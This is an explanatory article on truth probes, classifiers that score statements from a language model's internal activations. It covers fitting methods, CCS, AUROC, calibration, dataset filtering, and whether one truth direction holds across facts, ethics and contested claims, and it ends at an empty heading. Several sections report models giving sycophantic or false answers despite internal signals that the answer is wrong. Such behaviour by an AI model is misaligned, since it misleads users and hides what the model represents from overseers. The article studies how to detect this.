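# Truth probes on contested, vague and value-laden claims

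## What is a truth probe, and what does its score measure?

A truth probe is a small classifier that scores a statement as true or false from the numbers a language model computes while processing it, without using the model's own answer. Researchers build them because a model can output a falsehood even when its internal state holds enough information to identify it as false. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. They found a 40% difference between the accuracy of probes on the model's internal state and the accuracy of its written answers.

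The technique is older than the interest in truth. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes to study image-recognition networks, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, and in 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell applied the idea to language models and true statements. Most work since then has used easy facts, meaning statements with a clear, agreed and checkable truth value. Many of the sentences that people would most like to check are not like that. Five examples give the range:

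- an easy fact: "Riga is in Latvia"
- a disputed factual claim: "Raising the minimum wage reduces employment"
- a borderline case: "A man of 178 cm is tall"
- a moral claim: "Eating meat is wrong"
- a dated forecast: "At least 1 mm of rain will fall in Riga on 1 June 2030"

A truth probe returns a number for every contested, vague or value-laden claim. What that number means depends on how the probe works, so we explain that first.

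### Activations, layers and the last token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. Components called attention heads let the vector at one token draw on the vectors at earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final token to predict the next token.

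An activation is the vector at one layer and one token. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so a sentence of six tokens produces 192 activations, and researchers have to choose which to feed to the probe.

Researchers usually choose the layer by fitting a probe at each one and keeping the probe that does best on held-out statements. Accuracy depends on where the probe is fitted. When Li and colleagues fitted a separate probe to every attention head in LLaMA-7B, many did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. A linear probe seems to be enough, at least in mid-sized models. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that linear probes and small neural networks gave nearly identical layer-by-layer results across three model families.

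Most researchers take activations from the last token, often the full stop. Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave an experimental reason for this in *The Geometry of Truth*. They ran a model on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada and stored its activations. Then they ran it on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and swapped in the stored activations one at a time. Swaps at the last word of the statement and at the full stop after it were among those that moved the model's answer towards "TRUE", so information about the whole statement apparently collects there.

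Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, still object to this habit. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" is not true or false until the word "Latvia", yet when they applied a standard probe word by word, it produced confident scores at words like "the" and "city". In one longer text that contained a false statement and ended in a question mark, the score was 0.39 at the full stop, on the false side, and 0.95 at the question mark. This does little harm in a list of one-sentence statements, but in a newspaper paragraph someone would have to decide where each claim ends.

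### Fitting a probe with labels

Suppose a researcher has a few hundred statements with true/false labels, and one activation for each. The simplest probe needs only two averages. Let μ⁺ be the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones. The truth direction is the difference between them:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

To score a new activation x, take the midpoint m = ½(μ⁺ + μ⁻) and compute

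s(x) = θ · (x − m)

where the dot means "multiply coordinate by coordinate and add up". A positive score falls on the true side and a negative score on the false side. Many researchers then apply the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1 and turns a score of zero into 0.5.

Logistic regression is the main alternative. It sets p(x) = σ(w · x + b) and searches for the weights w and offset b that make the known labels most probable. It does this by minimising the average loss, which is −log p(x) for each true statement and −log(1 − p(x)) for each false one. With thousands of coordinates and a few hundred statements, a flat boundary can nearly always separate the training data perfectly, and then doubling w and b always lowers the loss. Without some limit on the size of w, the training scores therefore drift towards 0 and 1, so how extreme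 a score looks depends partly on how strictly w is limited.

Mean-difference and logistic-regression probes classify about equally well in larger models, but they can find different directions. Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answers moved. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes fitted to statements about cities, the mean-difference direction scored 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction 0.13. In the 70B model, they scored 0.58 and 0.55. So a probe can classify well in a smaller model even when its direction has little to do with how the model produces its answers.

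### An example in two dimensions

To see what a score is in two dimensions, suppose the true statements average (2, 1) and the false ones average (0, 1). The direction is then (2, 0), the midpoint is (1, 1), and the boundary is the vertical line where the first coordinate equals 1.

A statement at (1.5, 4) scores 2 × 0.5 = 1, which the sigmoid turns into 0.73. A statement at (5, 9) scores 2 × 4 = 8, which the sigmoid turns into 0.9997.

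The point (5, 9) is far from all the training data, even though its 0.9997 would mean near-certainty if read as a probability. Its squared distance is 3² + 8² = 73 from the true average and 5² + 8² = 89 from the false average, so it resembles neither group. The score of 8 is half the difference between 89 and 73. It reflects only that the point, which fits both groups very badly, fits the false group somewhat worse. The score measures distance from a boundary (multiplied here by two, the length of θ), not the strength of the evidence that the statement is true.

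The sigmoid of this score is a probability in one special case, when true and false statements are equally common and each form a round, bell-shaped cloud with a variance of 1. Real clouds are seldom round, so Marks and Tegmark use a corrected direction, Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ describes how the coordinates vary together within each group. They apply the correction only when the test statements come from the same source as the training statements.

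The correction can change the verdict completely. If each coordinate has a variance of 1 and the covariance between them is 0.5, the corrected direction is about (2.67, −1.33). The score of the statement at (1.5, 4) then drops from 0.73 to 0.06, and the score of the one at (5, 9) drops from 0.9997 to exactly 0.5. Both probes put the two training averages on the correct sides, so checking those averages would not reveal how much the probes disagree elsewhere.

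### Fitting a probe without labels

Labels are a problem if the aim is to find out something people do not already know. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that needs no labels.

CCS turns each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, one that ends in "Yes" (x⁺) and one that ends in "No" (x⁻). It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that the probe does not simply detect the last word. Then it searches for a probe p that minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all the pairs:

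consistency: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence: [min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}]²

The consistency term is zero when the scores of the two answers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that returned 0.5 for everything would meet this condition without distinguishing true statements from false ones. The confidence term penalizes such a probe because it is small only when at least one of the two scores is near zero. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of 0.01, while scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

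Burns and colleagues point out that the confidence term amounts to the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. Whether "A man of 178 cm is tall" must be either true or false is in question. If the training pairs include such a sentence, the loss still favours a score near 0 or 1, regardless of the activations. Burns and colleagues designed CCS for questions with well-defined answers, and they list calibration and less clear-cut questions as future work.

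On clear-cut questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. But the loss has no term for truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-no feature of the questions minimizes the loss equally well. If a feature h equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, setting p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero.

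The theorem shows only that such probes exist, and training might in principle avoid them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does. They took movie reviews that a 70-billion-parameter model could sort into positive and negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and in many runs CCS perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". When they instead inserted the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes tracked Alice's opinion. CCS tends to find the most salient feature, meaning the one that stands out most strongly in the activations. That feature may well be truth for easy questions, but it could be political leaning for a sentence about the minimum wage.

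Training on labelled statements reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) found that both CCS and the labelled probes of Azaria and Mitchell failed to generalise in very basic ways, for instance to statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that their probes cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", which coincide for statements like the one about Riga.

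### AUROC and calibration

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

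AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the statements. If a researcher doubled θ in the two-dimensional example, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but the statement that scored 0.73 would now score 0.88. A high AUROC is therefore no reason to trust the size of any single score.

An AUROC also holds only for the kind of text it was measured on. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured an AUROC of at least 0.96 on plain true/false statements with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The AUROC fell as they used typos, odd word order or translation to make the text less like ordinary prose, even though they fitted a new probe to each altered version. For contested claims, a more important limit is that computing an AUROC requires labels. Of the five example sentences, only the one about Riga has a label that everyone accepts today.

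A probe is well calibrated if its scores match how often statements are true, so that about 70% of the statements it scores at about 0.7 are true. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found that logistic-regression probes on the model GPT-J were well calibrated, and they attributed much of the probes' advantage over the model's own answers to this. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that applying a sigmoid to a distance does not produce calibrated probabilities. They can both be right, because logistic regression adjusts its scores to fit the labels, and Liu and colleagues tested on held-out questions from the same datasets as the training questions. The mean-difference formula doesn't make this adjustment. Neither result gives much reason to expect calibration on a new kind of sentence.

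Even a calibrated score may measure a model's expected performance. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), some of the probes learn to predict how often a model answers a question correctly across 50 attempts. A score of 0.7 from such a probe means the model is expected to answer correctly about 70% of the time, not that a given claim is 70% likely to be true.

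Others interpret the score as the model's own degree of belief. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this interpretation in *Truth-value judgment in language models* by placing an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters before a statement. Neither should affect a sensible degree of belief, but the scores often shifted, so if they do measure belief, that belief is unstable.

### Why a score of 0.5 is ambiguous

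A middling score may mean that the model is unsure. It may also mean, according to Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, that the probe can't separate true from false in that part of the activation space. They argue that the two cases look the same without calibration.

The two-dimensional example shows why. Every point on the line where the first coordinate is 1 scores exactly 0.5, including (1, 1), which is halfway between the groups, and (1, 50), which is unlike anything in the training data.

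The final CCS score for a question is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). This average is 0.5 when both answers score 0.5, but also when both score 0.9, which means the probe marks a statement and its negation as true. Anyone who keeps only the final score will miss this contradiction.

If a probe gives 0.5 to the claim that a 178 cm man is tall, a partial check is to run it on clear cases with nearly the same wording, such as men of 150 cm and 205 cm. If the probe cannot rank those two correctly, its score for the 178 cm man is meaningless. A correct ranking makes a broken probe a less likely explanation for the 0.5, though the score might still track the number in the sentence rather than the truth of the claim.

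### Unknown, disputed, indeterminate, not truth-apt, not yet settled

Even if a score of 0.5 were reliable, we couldn't tell from it what, if anything, is wrong with the sentence, because at least five different conditions could produce that score.

A claim is unknown to a person or system that lacks the information to tell whether it is true, so the same claim can be unknown to one and known to another. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". Any map shows that this is false, but a model could not assess it if the name Bissau never appeared in its training data.

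A claim is disputed when informed people, or large parts of the public, disagree about it, as they do about the minimum wage. It may still be definitely true or false, and one side may know which it is.

A claim is indeterminate when even all the relevant facts do not settle whether it is true. For example, we may know a man's height to the millimetre, and "tall" may still neither clearly apply to him nor clearly fail to apply. Some philosophers deny that claims are ever indeterminate in this way. They hold that "tall" has a sharp cut-off that nobody can know, so a borderline claim is true or false but we cannot know which.

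A sentence is truth-apt if it can be true or false, so "Close the door" is not truth-apt. Some philosophers think "Eating meat is wrong" is not truth-apt either, because they take it to express an attitude. Others think it is as truth-apt as "Riga is in Latvia".

A forecast is unsettled because the event that will decide it has not happened yet. Anyone with rain gauge readings from Riga will be able to label the example on 2 June 2030, but the other sentences cannot be settled by waiting for an event.

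The conditions can overlap. "Raising the minimum wage reduces employment" leaves out how large the rise is, where it happens and over what period, so part of the dispute may be about what the sentence means. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add a third class for statements that are neither true nor false, and they include contested claims, underspecified claims and claims about unfamiliar places in it. This is practical for building a classifier, but it groups gaps in a model's training data with disagreements among economists.

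## Which statements are probes trained on, and which are left out?

Researchers normally train truth probes on statements like "Riga is in Latvia" and leave out the other four kinds because those have no agreed labels. As a result, it is hard to tell from the training data what a score on the claim about the minimum wage would mean.

### How researchers remove hard cases

Marks and Tegmark wanted statements that were "uncontroversial, unambiguous, and simple enough" that the model would probably know whether they were true. For their 1,496 statements about cities, they took cities of more than 500,000 people from a geographical database, dropped any that shared a name with another city on the list, and used only widely recognised countries. For their Spanish-English translations, the first author, who speaks Spanish, deleted words with more than one good translation.

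Despite this careful procedure, one of the published examples is a disputed statement, "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", labelled "true". Russia annexed Sevastopol in 2014 and governs it, but most governments still regard it as Ukrainian. The label is defensible, but it matches one side's position in the dispute, and nothing in the dataset distinguishes it from uncontested labels.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use only what they call "simple relational statements", which link two things, such as a city and a country or a drug and the illness it treats. They argue that testing whether a probe detects truth at all requires statements whose truth is clear, checkable and independent of context. This is a fair argument, but it leaves out the contested and underspecified claims that their theory places in a third class, "neither". Every neither statement in their data is about invented things,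 as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They suggest studying texts that reflect human uncertainty in future work.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use more kinds of statement: those true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or ethically. They still filtered out ambiguous examples by hand. Their ethical items describe behaviour "generally recognized as ethical", such as giving a jury correct information. The training data therefore includes moral claims, but only those on which almost everyone agrees, which rules out claims like "Eating meat is wrong".

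In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) automated the screening. They started from Wikipedia articles that the site's editors class as "vital" and used a language model to remove those on politically or socially controversial subjects. For each of the 1,149 articles they used, a second model wrote four "widely known, uncontroversial" true claims and a minimally edited false version of each. For example, one true claim is that *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film, and the false version calls it a romantic comedy. They held out 230 of these articles for testing, trained their probes on statements from the rest, and then applied the probes to controversial claims. Because the model was asked for widely known claims, "true" and "widely believed" almost certainly coincide in the training data.

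### CommonClaim, a dataset that kept the hard cases

CommonClaim, an older dataset, gives an idea of what such material looks like before cleaning. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) built it in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* for a red-teaming experiment, which searched for prompts that make a model output falsehoods. They prompted a version of GPT-3 with openings such as "A weird fact:" and "A counterintuitive fact:", discarded the 15% of outputs that least resembled factual claims, and ended up with 20,000 statements.

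Casper and colleagues then asked contractors to label each statement by how likely a typical person would be to know that it was reasonably true or false. After reading some of the output, they added a third label, "neither", for opinions and for statements that were vague, obscure or otherwise hard to classify. The statements labelled "neither" include "Rainforests are amazing places", which is an opinion, and "There is no legal definition of the word 'crayfish' in the United States", which a lawyer could look up.

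Two contractors independently labelled each statement as true by common knowledge, false or neither, and they agreed on only 60.5% of the statements. If one chose "neither" and the other chose "true" or "false", Casper and colleagues used the "true" or "false" label. If one chose "true" and the other "false", they counted the statement as neither. The final labels were 60% true, 22% false and 18% neither.

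When Marks and Tegmark adapted CommonClaim as a test set, they kept only statements that both contractors had labelled true or both had labelled false. They then deleted surplus true statements until the two groups were equal, which left 4,450 of the original 20,000. Half of 4,450 is 2,225, so the contractors must have agreed on "false" for about 11% of the full dataset. Together with the totals that Casper and colleagues report, this is enough to work out the whole breakdown:

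| The two contractors' labels | Share of the 20,000 | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| both "true" | about 43% | true |
| "true" and "neither" | about 17% | true |
| both "false" | about 11% | false |
| "false" and "neither" | about 11% | false |
| "true" and "false" | about 12% | neither |
| both "neither" | about 6% | neither |

About half of the statements with the final label "false" got it from only one contractor's judgement. The contractors contradicted each other on most of the statements in the "neither" class. They agreed that a statement was neither true nor false for only about 6% of all the statements.

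Marks and Tegmark kept only the CommonClaim statements that were unanimously labeled true or false, which excluded about 46% of the dataset as hard to label. The other three teams built their sets of true and false statements from different sources, so they don't include CommonClaim's hard cases either. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that statements with unanimous labels can still be ambiguous. For example, "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" is labeled true, although a botanist and a cook might disagree about it.

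CommonClaim's instruction to think of a typical person also matters, because a label for common knowledge is not quite a label for truth. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked 2,046 people whether they agreed with everyday statements and whether they thought most other people would. For the statement that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, 89% of the raters agreed, but all of them expected most others to agree. The CommonClaim instruction is closer to the second question, so a probe trained on its labels would be fitted to perceived consensus, however well it performed.

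### Why easy facts cannot show what a probe has learned

In statistics, a quantity is "identified" if the data could in principle distinguish it from its rivals. A set of easy facts does not identify truth, because it cannot distinguish being true from being widely believed, being what an expert would say, or being what a polite assistant would endorse.

1. On easy facts, all four properties produce the same labels. "Riga is in Latvia" has all of them and "Riga is in Peru" has none.
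2. The fitting procedure uses only activations and labels. Fitting a probe for truth and fitting one for popular belief are therefore the same calculation, with the same result.
3. Testing on further easy facts doesn't help. A probe that is 99% accurate for truth is also 99% accurate for the other three.
4. On a statement where the properties differ, the score can match only some of them, and neither the training data nor the test results show which.

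As a toy example, suppose an activation has one coordinate for truth, which is 1 or −1, and one for popular belief, which is 3 or −3 because belief is more salient in this model. Every easy truth is at (1, 3) and every easy falsehood is at (−1, −3). The mean-difference direction is (2, 6) and the midpoint is zero, so the truths score 20, the falsehoods score −20, and the probe classifies them all correctly.

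A popular misconception, at (−1, 3), scores 2 × (−1) + 6 × 3 = 16, which is far on the true side. If belief were only as salient as truth, with values of 1 and −1, the misconception would score 0, which the sigmoid turns into 0.5. Someone might mistake that for uncertainty, but it would come from two clear signals cancelling out.

The problem in this example goes away if the training set includes enough misconceptions and little-known truths to make all four combinations of truth and popular belief equally common. The true statements then average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the direction becomes (2, 0) and popular belief no longer affects the score. This is feasible because there are plenty of misconceptions that experts agree are false. Separating truth from expert opinion is much harder, because it requires statements on which the experts are wrong and the labeler knows they are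 wrong.

The running examples have different combinations of the four properties. The entries below are rough, and some would vary by country or assistant.

| Statement | True? | Widely believed? | What would an expert say? | Would a polite assistant endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Raising the minimum wage reduces employment | disputed | opinion is divided | it depends on the size of the rise | gives both sides |
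| A man of 178 cm is tall | borderline | some say yes, some no | gives his percentile | perhaps, if he is the one asking |
| Eating meat is wrong | disputed, perhaps not truth-apt | mostly no | ethicists disagree | takes no side |
| At least 1 mm of rain will fall in Riga on 1 June 2030 | not yet settled | no common view | gives a probability based on past years | points out that it is too early to know |

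If a probe gave "Eating meat is wrong" a score of 0.1, that could simply mean most people reject the claim. A score of 0.5 could mean that assistants usually decline to take a side.

Researchers can also try to separate truth from what the user expects by changing the prompt instead of the statement. Ying and colleagues told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, so that the user would expect false statements. Because truth and expectation are opposites here, a probe that closely tracked either one would have an AUROC near 0 or near 1. Probes fitted to ordinary statements scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither closely.

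Schouten and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily separate a model's beliefs from commonly held ones, but they consider their results valuable regardless of whose beliefs they are. That is reasonable for their purpose, which was to study how scores respond to context, but less so for someone who wants to use a probe to check a claim on which common belief may be wrong.

### Levinstein and Herrmann's version

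Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2023 that we can train and test probes only on statements we can already label, although we would like them to work on statements that nobody can label with confidence. Their five examples are whether Barry Bonds is the best baseball player ever, whether a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment, whether France is hexagonal, whether we are morally responsible for our choices, and whether ambition drove Caesar to invade Gaul.

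They then list eleven properties that a probe might detect instead of truth while still doing very well on the original test data. Two of these are "true or ambiguous" and "true and verifiable". They give identical labels on easy facts, so a probe that detected one would have the same published accuracy as a probe that detected the other. But the two probes would probably disagree about the man of 178 cm. The first would give the claim a high score because it is ambiguous, and the second would give it a low score if no measurement could verify it, which seems likely.

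Levinstein and Herrmann accept that better training sets can rule out some of the eleven, but argue that nobody can rule out all of them without including statements that can't be labelled correctly. They also point out that a probe learns to predict the label, so if some labels repeat popular mistakes, a probe that detects popular belief will score better than one that detects truth. One of the datasets they used includes the statement that humans have five senses, which many children learn at school, although physiologists also count others, such as balance.

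Methods that need no labels, such as CCS, could include contested statements in their training data, but the CCS loss doesn't single out truth either. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of "true and commonly believed", a property that would satisfy the loss's consistency condition equally well. When they ran CCS on simple facts and their negations, its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one, so the probe had learned to detect the word "not".

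In their best-known result, Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural networks on activations from LLaMA 30B, using labelled statements on several topics, and tested them on held-out scientific facts. Accuracy was 81% to 83%, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would have been right only about 18% of the time, so the negation did affect the scores, but too little. When they added the original scientific facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

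The negation failure looks easier to fix than the identification problem. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated city statements to the training data improved results, largely because the probes did better on negated translations. But adding any number of negated city statements would not separate "true" from "widely believed".

### How much does wording explain?

If the word "not" can make a probe misclassify a statement, the probe might be responding mostly to the statement's wording. The standard check is to train a second classifier on the text instead of the model's activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the more common label.

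Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, fitted classifiers to short sequences of letters and words in the datasets of Marks and Tegmark, and called their accuracy the floor. Within a single dataset, the floor was near chance for most topics. But it reached 0.97 to 0.99 for comparisons of numbers, such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", because the answer follows from the number words. High probe accuracy on those comparisons is therefore very little evidence that the probe detects truth.

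The more telling test is to train on one topic and test on another, since word patterns seldom carry over. A text classifier trained on the number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations had an accuracy of 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97. Garg expresses this as the share of the available improvement that the probe achieves:

(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor) = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.94

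When trained on city statements and their negations and tested on negated translations, the text classifier scored 0.50 and the probes scored 0.96 to 0.99. Wording alone therefore doesn't explain most of the accuracy that Marks and Tegmark published.

They had themselves ruled out another explanation, that their probes merely detect probable text. Probes they trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the true/false datasets, particularly where true statements tended to be less probable than false ones.

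These controls are good evidence that truth probes do more than count words, but they don't rebut the identification argument. A text classifier has no information about which country people believe each city is in, so it would fail on city statements even if the probe detected only popular belief.

The result for cities and translations may not hold for more opinionated text. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports the same kind of control for probes that detect sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Classifiers that used only the text of the responses had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97, which were 0.01 to 0.08 below those of the probes. Contested claims may well resemble those responses more than statements about cities, because opposing sides often use different vocabulary. For example, "death tax" and "estate tax" name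 the same tax, but a text classifier could use the choice of term to help predict a speaker's politics.

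## Does one truth direction cover different kinds of truth?

A probe trained on statements about cities can work on "Eating meat is wrong" only if the model represents truth in roughly the same way for both kinds of claim. Researchers disagree about whether models do this. Some have found a truth direction that works across topics and sentence forms. Others have trained probes on different tasks and found directions with little in common. Ying and colleagues tested ethical as well as factual statements, and argue that both sides are right.

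### One direction for truth, another for "not"

The case for a general truth direction starts with probes' trouble with negated statements. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains this trouble using two directions. A general direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not they are negated, while a polarity-sensitive direction separates them in affirmative statements but points the opposite way in negated ones.

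*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives a simple recipe for finding both. Let t_A be the average activation of affirmative truths minus that of affirmative falsehoods, and let t_N be the same difference for negated statements. Then, up to length:

general direction = t_A + t_N

polarity-sensitive direction = t_A − t_N

Suppose the four groups are at the points in this table. Then t_A is (2, 4) and t_N is (2, −4), so the general direction lies along the first coordinate and the polarity-sensitive direction along the second. A mean-difference probe fitted only to affirmative statements uses the direction (2, 4), and one fitted to all four groups uses (2, 0).

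| Group | Activation | Score with (2, 4) | Score with (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| affirmative, true | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| affirmative, false | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| negated, true | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| negated, false | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The affirmative-only probe gets every negated statement wrong. If the second coordinate were 1 or −1 instead of 2 or −2, the probe would score every negated statement at exactly 0. If the coordinate were even closer to 0, the probe would get them all right. How badly a probe fails therefore depends on how strong the polarity signal is compared with the truth signal.

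Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional pattern in models from the Gemma and LLaMA families and built a classifier on it. According to Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, the classifier finds a truth direction, then a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, and fits a logistic regression to the two resulting numbers. Bürger and colleagues report 93.8% accuracy on 52 realistic scenarios in which a model lies, although they trained the classifier on simple statements. An earlier summary of *Truth is Universal* gave the figure as 95%, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression and 73% for CCS.

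A reader of that summary asked whether the general direction might be a mixture of other features, and the team replied that it could not rule this out. A mixture could fail on a new kind of text, and nobody can test every kind.

Probes also generalize better when trained on more varied data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone. It reached 82% accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% across eight other datasets. Asking the model directly averaged 63% on those eight. When they trained on more than 40 datasets, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of task rose to about 70%. An average of ten examples per dataset was enough, so variety mattered more than quantity. They see this as support for a universal boundary between true and false. It is some support, but guessing would score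 50%, and probes score well above 70% on familiar material.

### Nearly unrelated directions

The usual way to compare two directions a and b is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where |a| is the length of a. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, or "orthogonal".

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Probes transferred well only between similar datasets, such as two sets of general-knowledge questions whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Probes trained on six datasets did not work well on the seventh, and neither did a more elaborate classifier that could switch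 between 16 small neural networks.

Azizian and colleagues also tried to compensate for poor transfer with a stricter cut-off. On an unseen dataset, ordinary probes accepted 34% of the wrong answers on average. The strictest method cut that to 9% but accepted only 24% of the right answers.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports still lower cosines between the directions for school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models of up to 8 billion parameters. No pair of directions, including the two for science questions, had a cosine above 0.31, and most were within 0.17 of zero.

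"Orthogonal" overstates how separate some of these directions are. The activations that Azizian and colleagues used have 3,584 coordinates, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 is considerable overlap. They also probed whether the model's own answers were correct, which is a different task from judging a statement someone else wrote. The probes might be detecting signs of a faulty calculation in arithmetic and of an unfamiliar name in biology, even if the model represents the truth of other people's statements in a single way. The poor transfer is harder to dismiss, because Azizian and colleagues measured it directly.

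### Five kinds of truth in one model

Ying and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. They used about 1,200 statements for each of four kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), logical ("99 < 100") and fictional ("Peter Pan can fly"). In the 4,000 ethical items, the user instead describes an action and the assistant replies "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", so the probe classifies a verdict on someone's conduct. For all five kinds, they averaged the layer 33 activations over the reply and fitted a logistic regression.

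Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of truth it was trained on, and the probes transferred well among all five kinds. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical statements. The transfer to and from the ethical items is the most surprising result, since a statement about triangles and a moral judgment about lying to a jury share so little vocabulary.

Almost everyone agrees about the conduct in the ethical items, so a direction for "widely accepted" would transfer to them as well as one for "true". The result therefore doesn't establish that the model treats moral claims as it treats facts, and it provides no evidence about disputed moral claims.

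The same probes failed on sycophantic lies. To create these, Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked them again with an introduction from a supposed expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. They paired each lie with a case in which the same expert favoured the model's original answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these pairs, barely better than guessing.

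Some of these switches may not be lies. A model that defers to a physics professor may have changed its estimate of the right answer, as a student might. Llama switched less often when it was more confident at the start, which is as consistent with a changed estimate as with lying. If the estimate did change, a probe that scored the new answer as true would be measuring the model's state correctly.

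Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models do detect the error. In twelve models, many of the attention heads most involved in sycophancy were also among those most involved in telling true statements from false ones. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its sycophancy rate from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed (69% to 70%). Probes restricted to the shared part of the activations transferred between the two tasks with an AUROC of 0.83 in Gemma but only 0.55 in Llama. Pandey used different models and general-knowledge questions, so the two studies may not conflict.

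Pandey's test on opinions is more relevant to contested claims. The direction that separated agreeing from disagreeing with an opinion was nearly at right angles to the direction for factual error, with cosines between −0.14 and 0.14. Agreeing with an opinion isn't the same as representing it as true, so this is only weak evidence that a probe for factual error would not work on opinions.

Training models as assistants may have made probes transfer less well to sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, which were trained only to predict text. On sycophantic lies, probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. In the Qwen models, the gap appeared only when the team limited the probe's weights more strictly, so it depends partly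 on how they fitted the probes.

### Can one probe be trained to cover everything?

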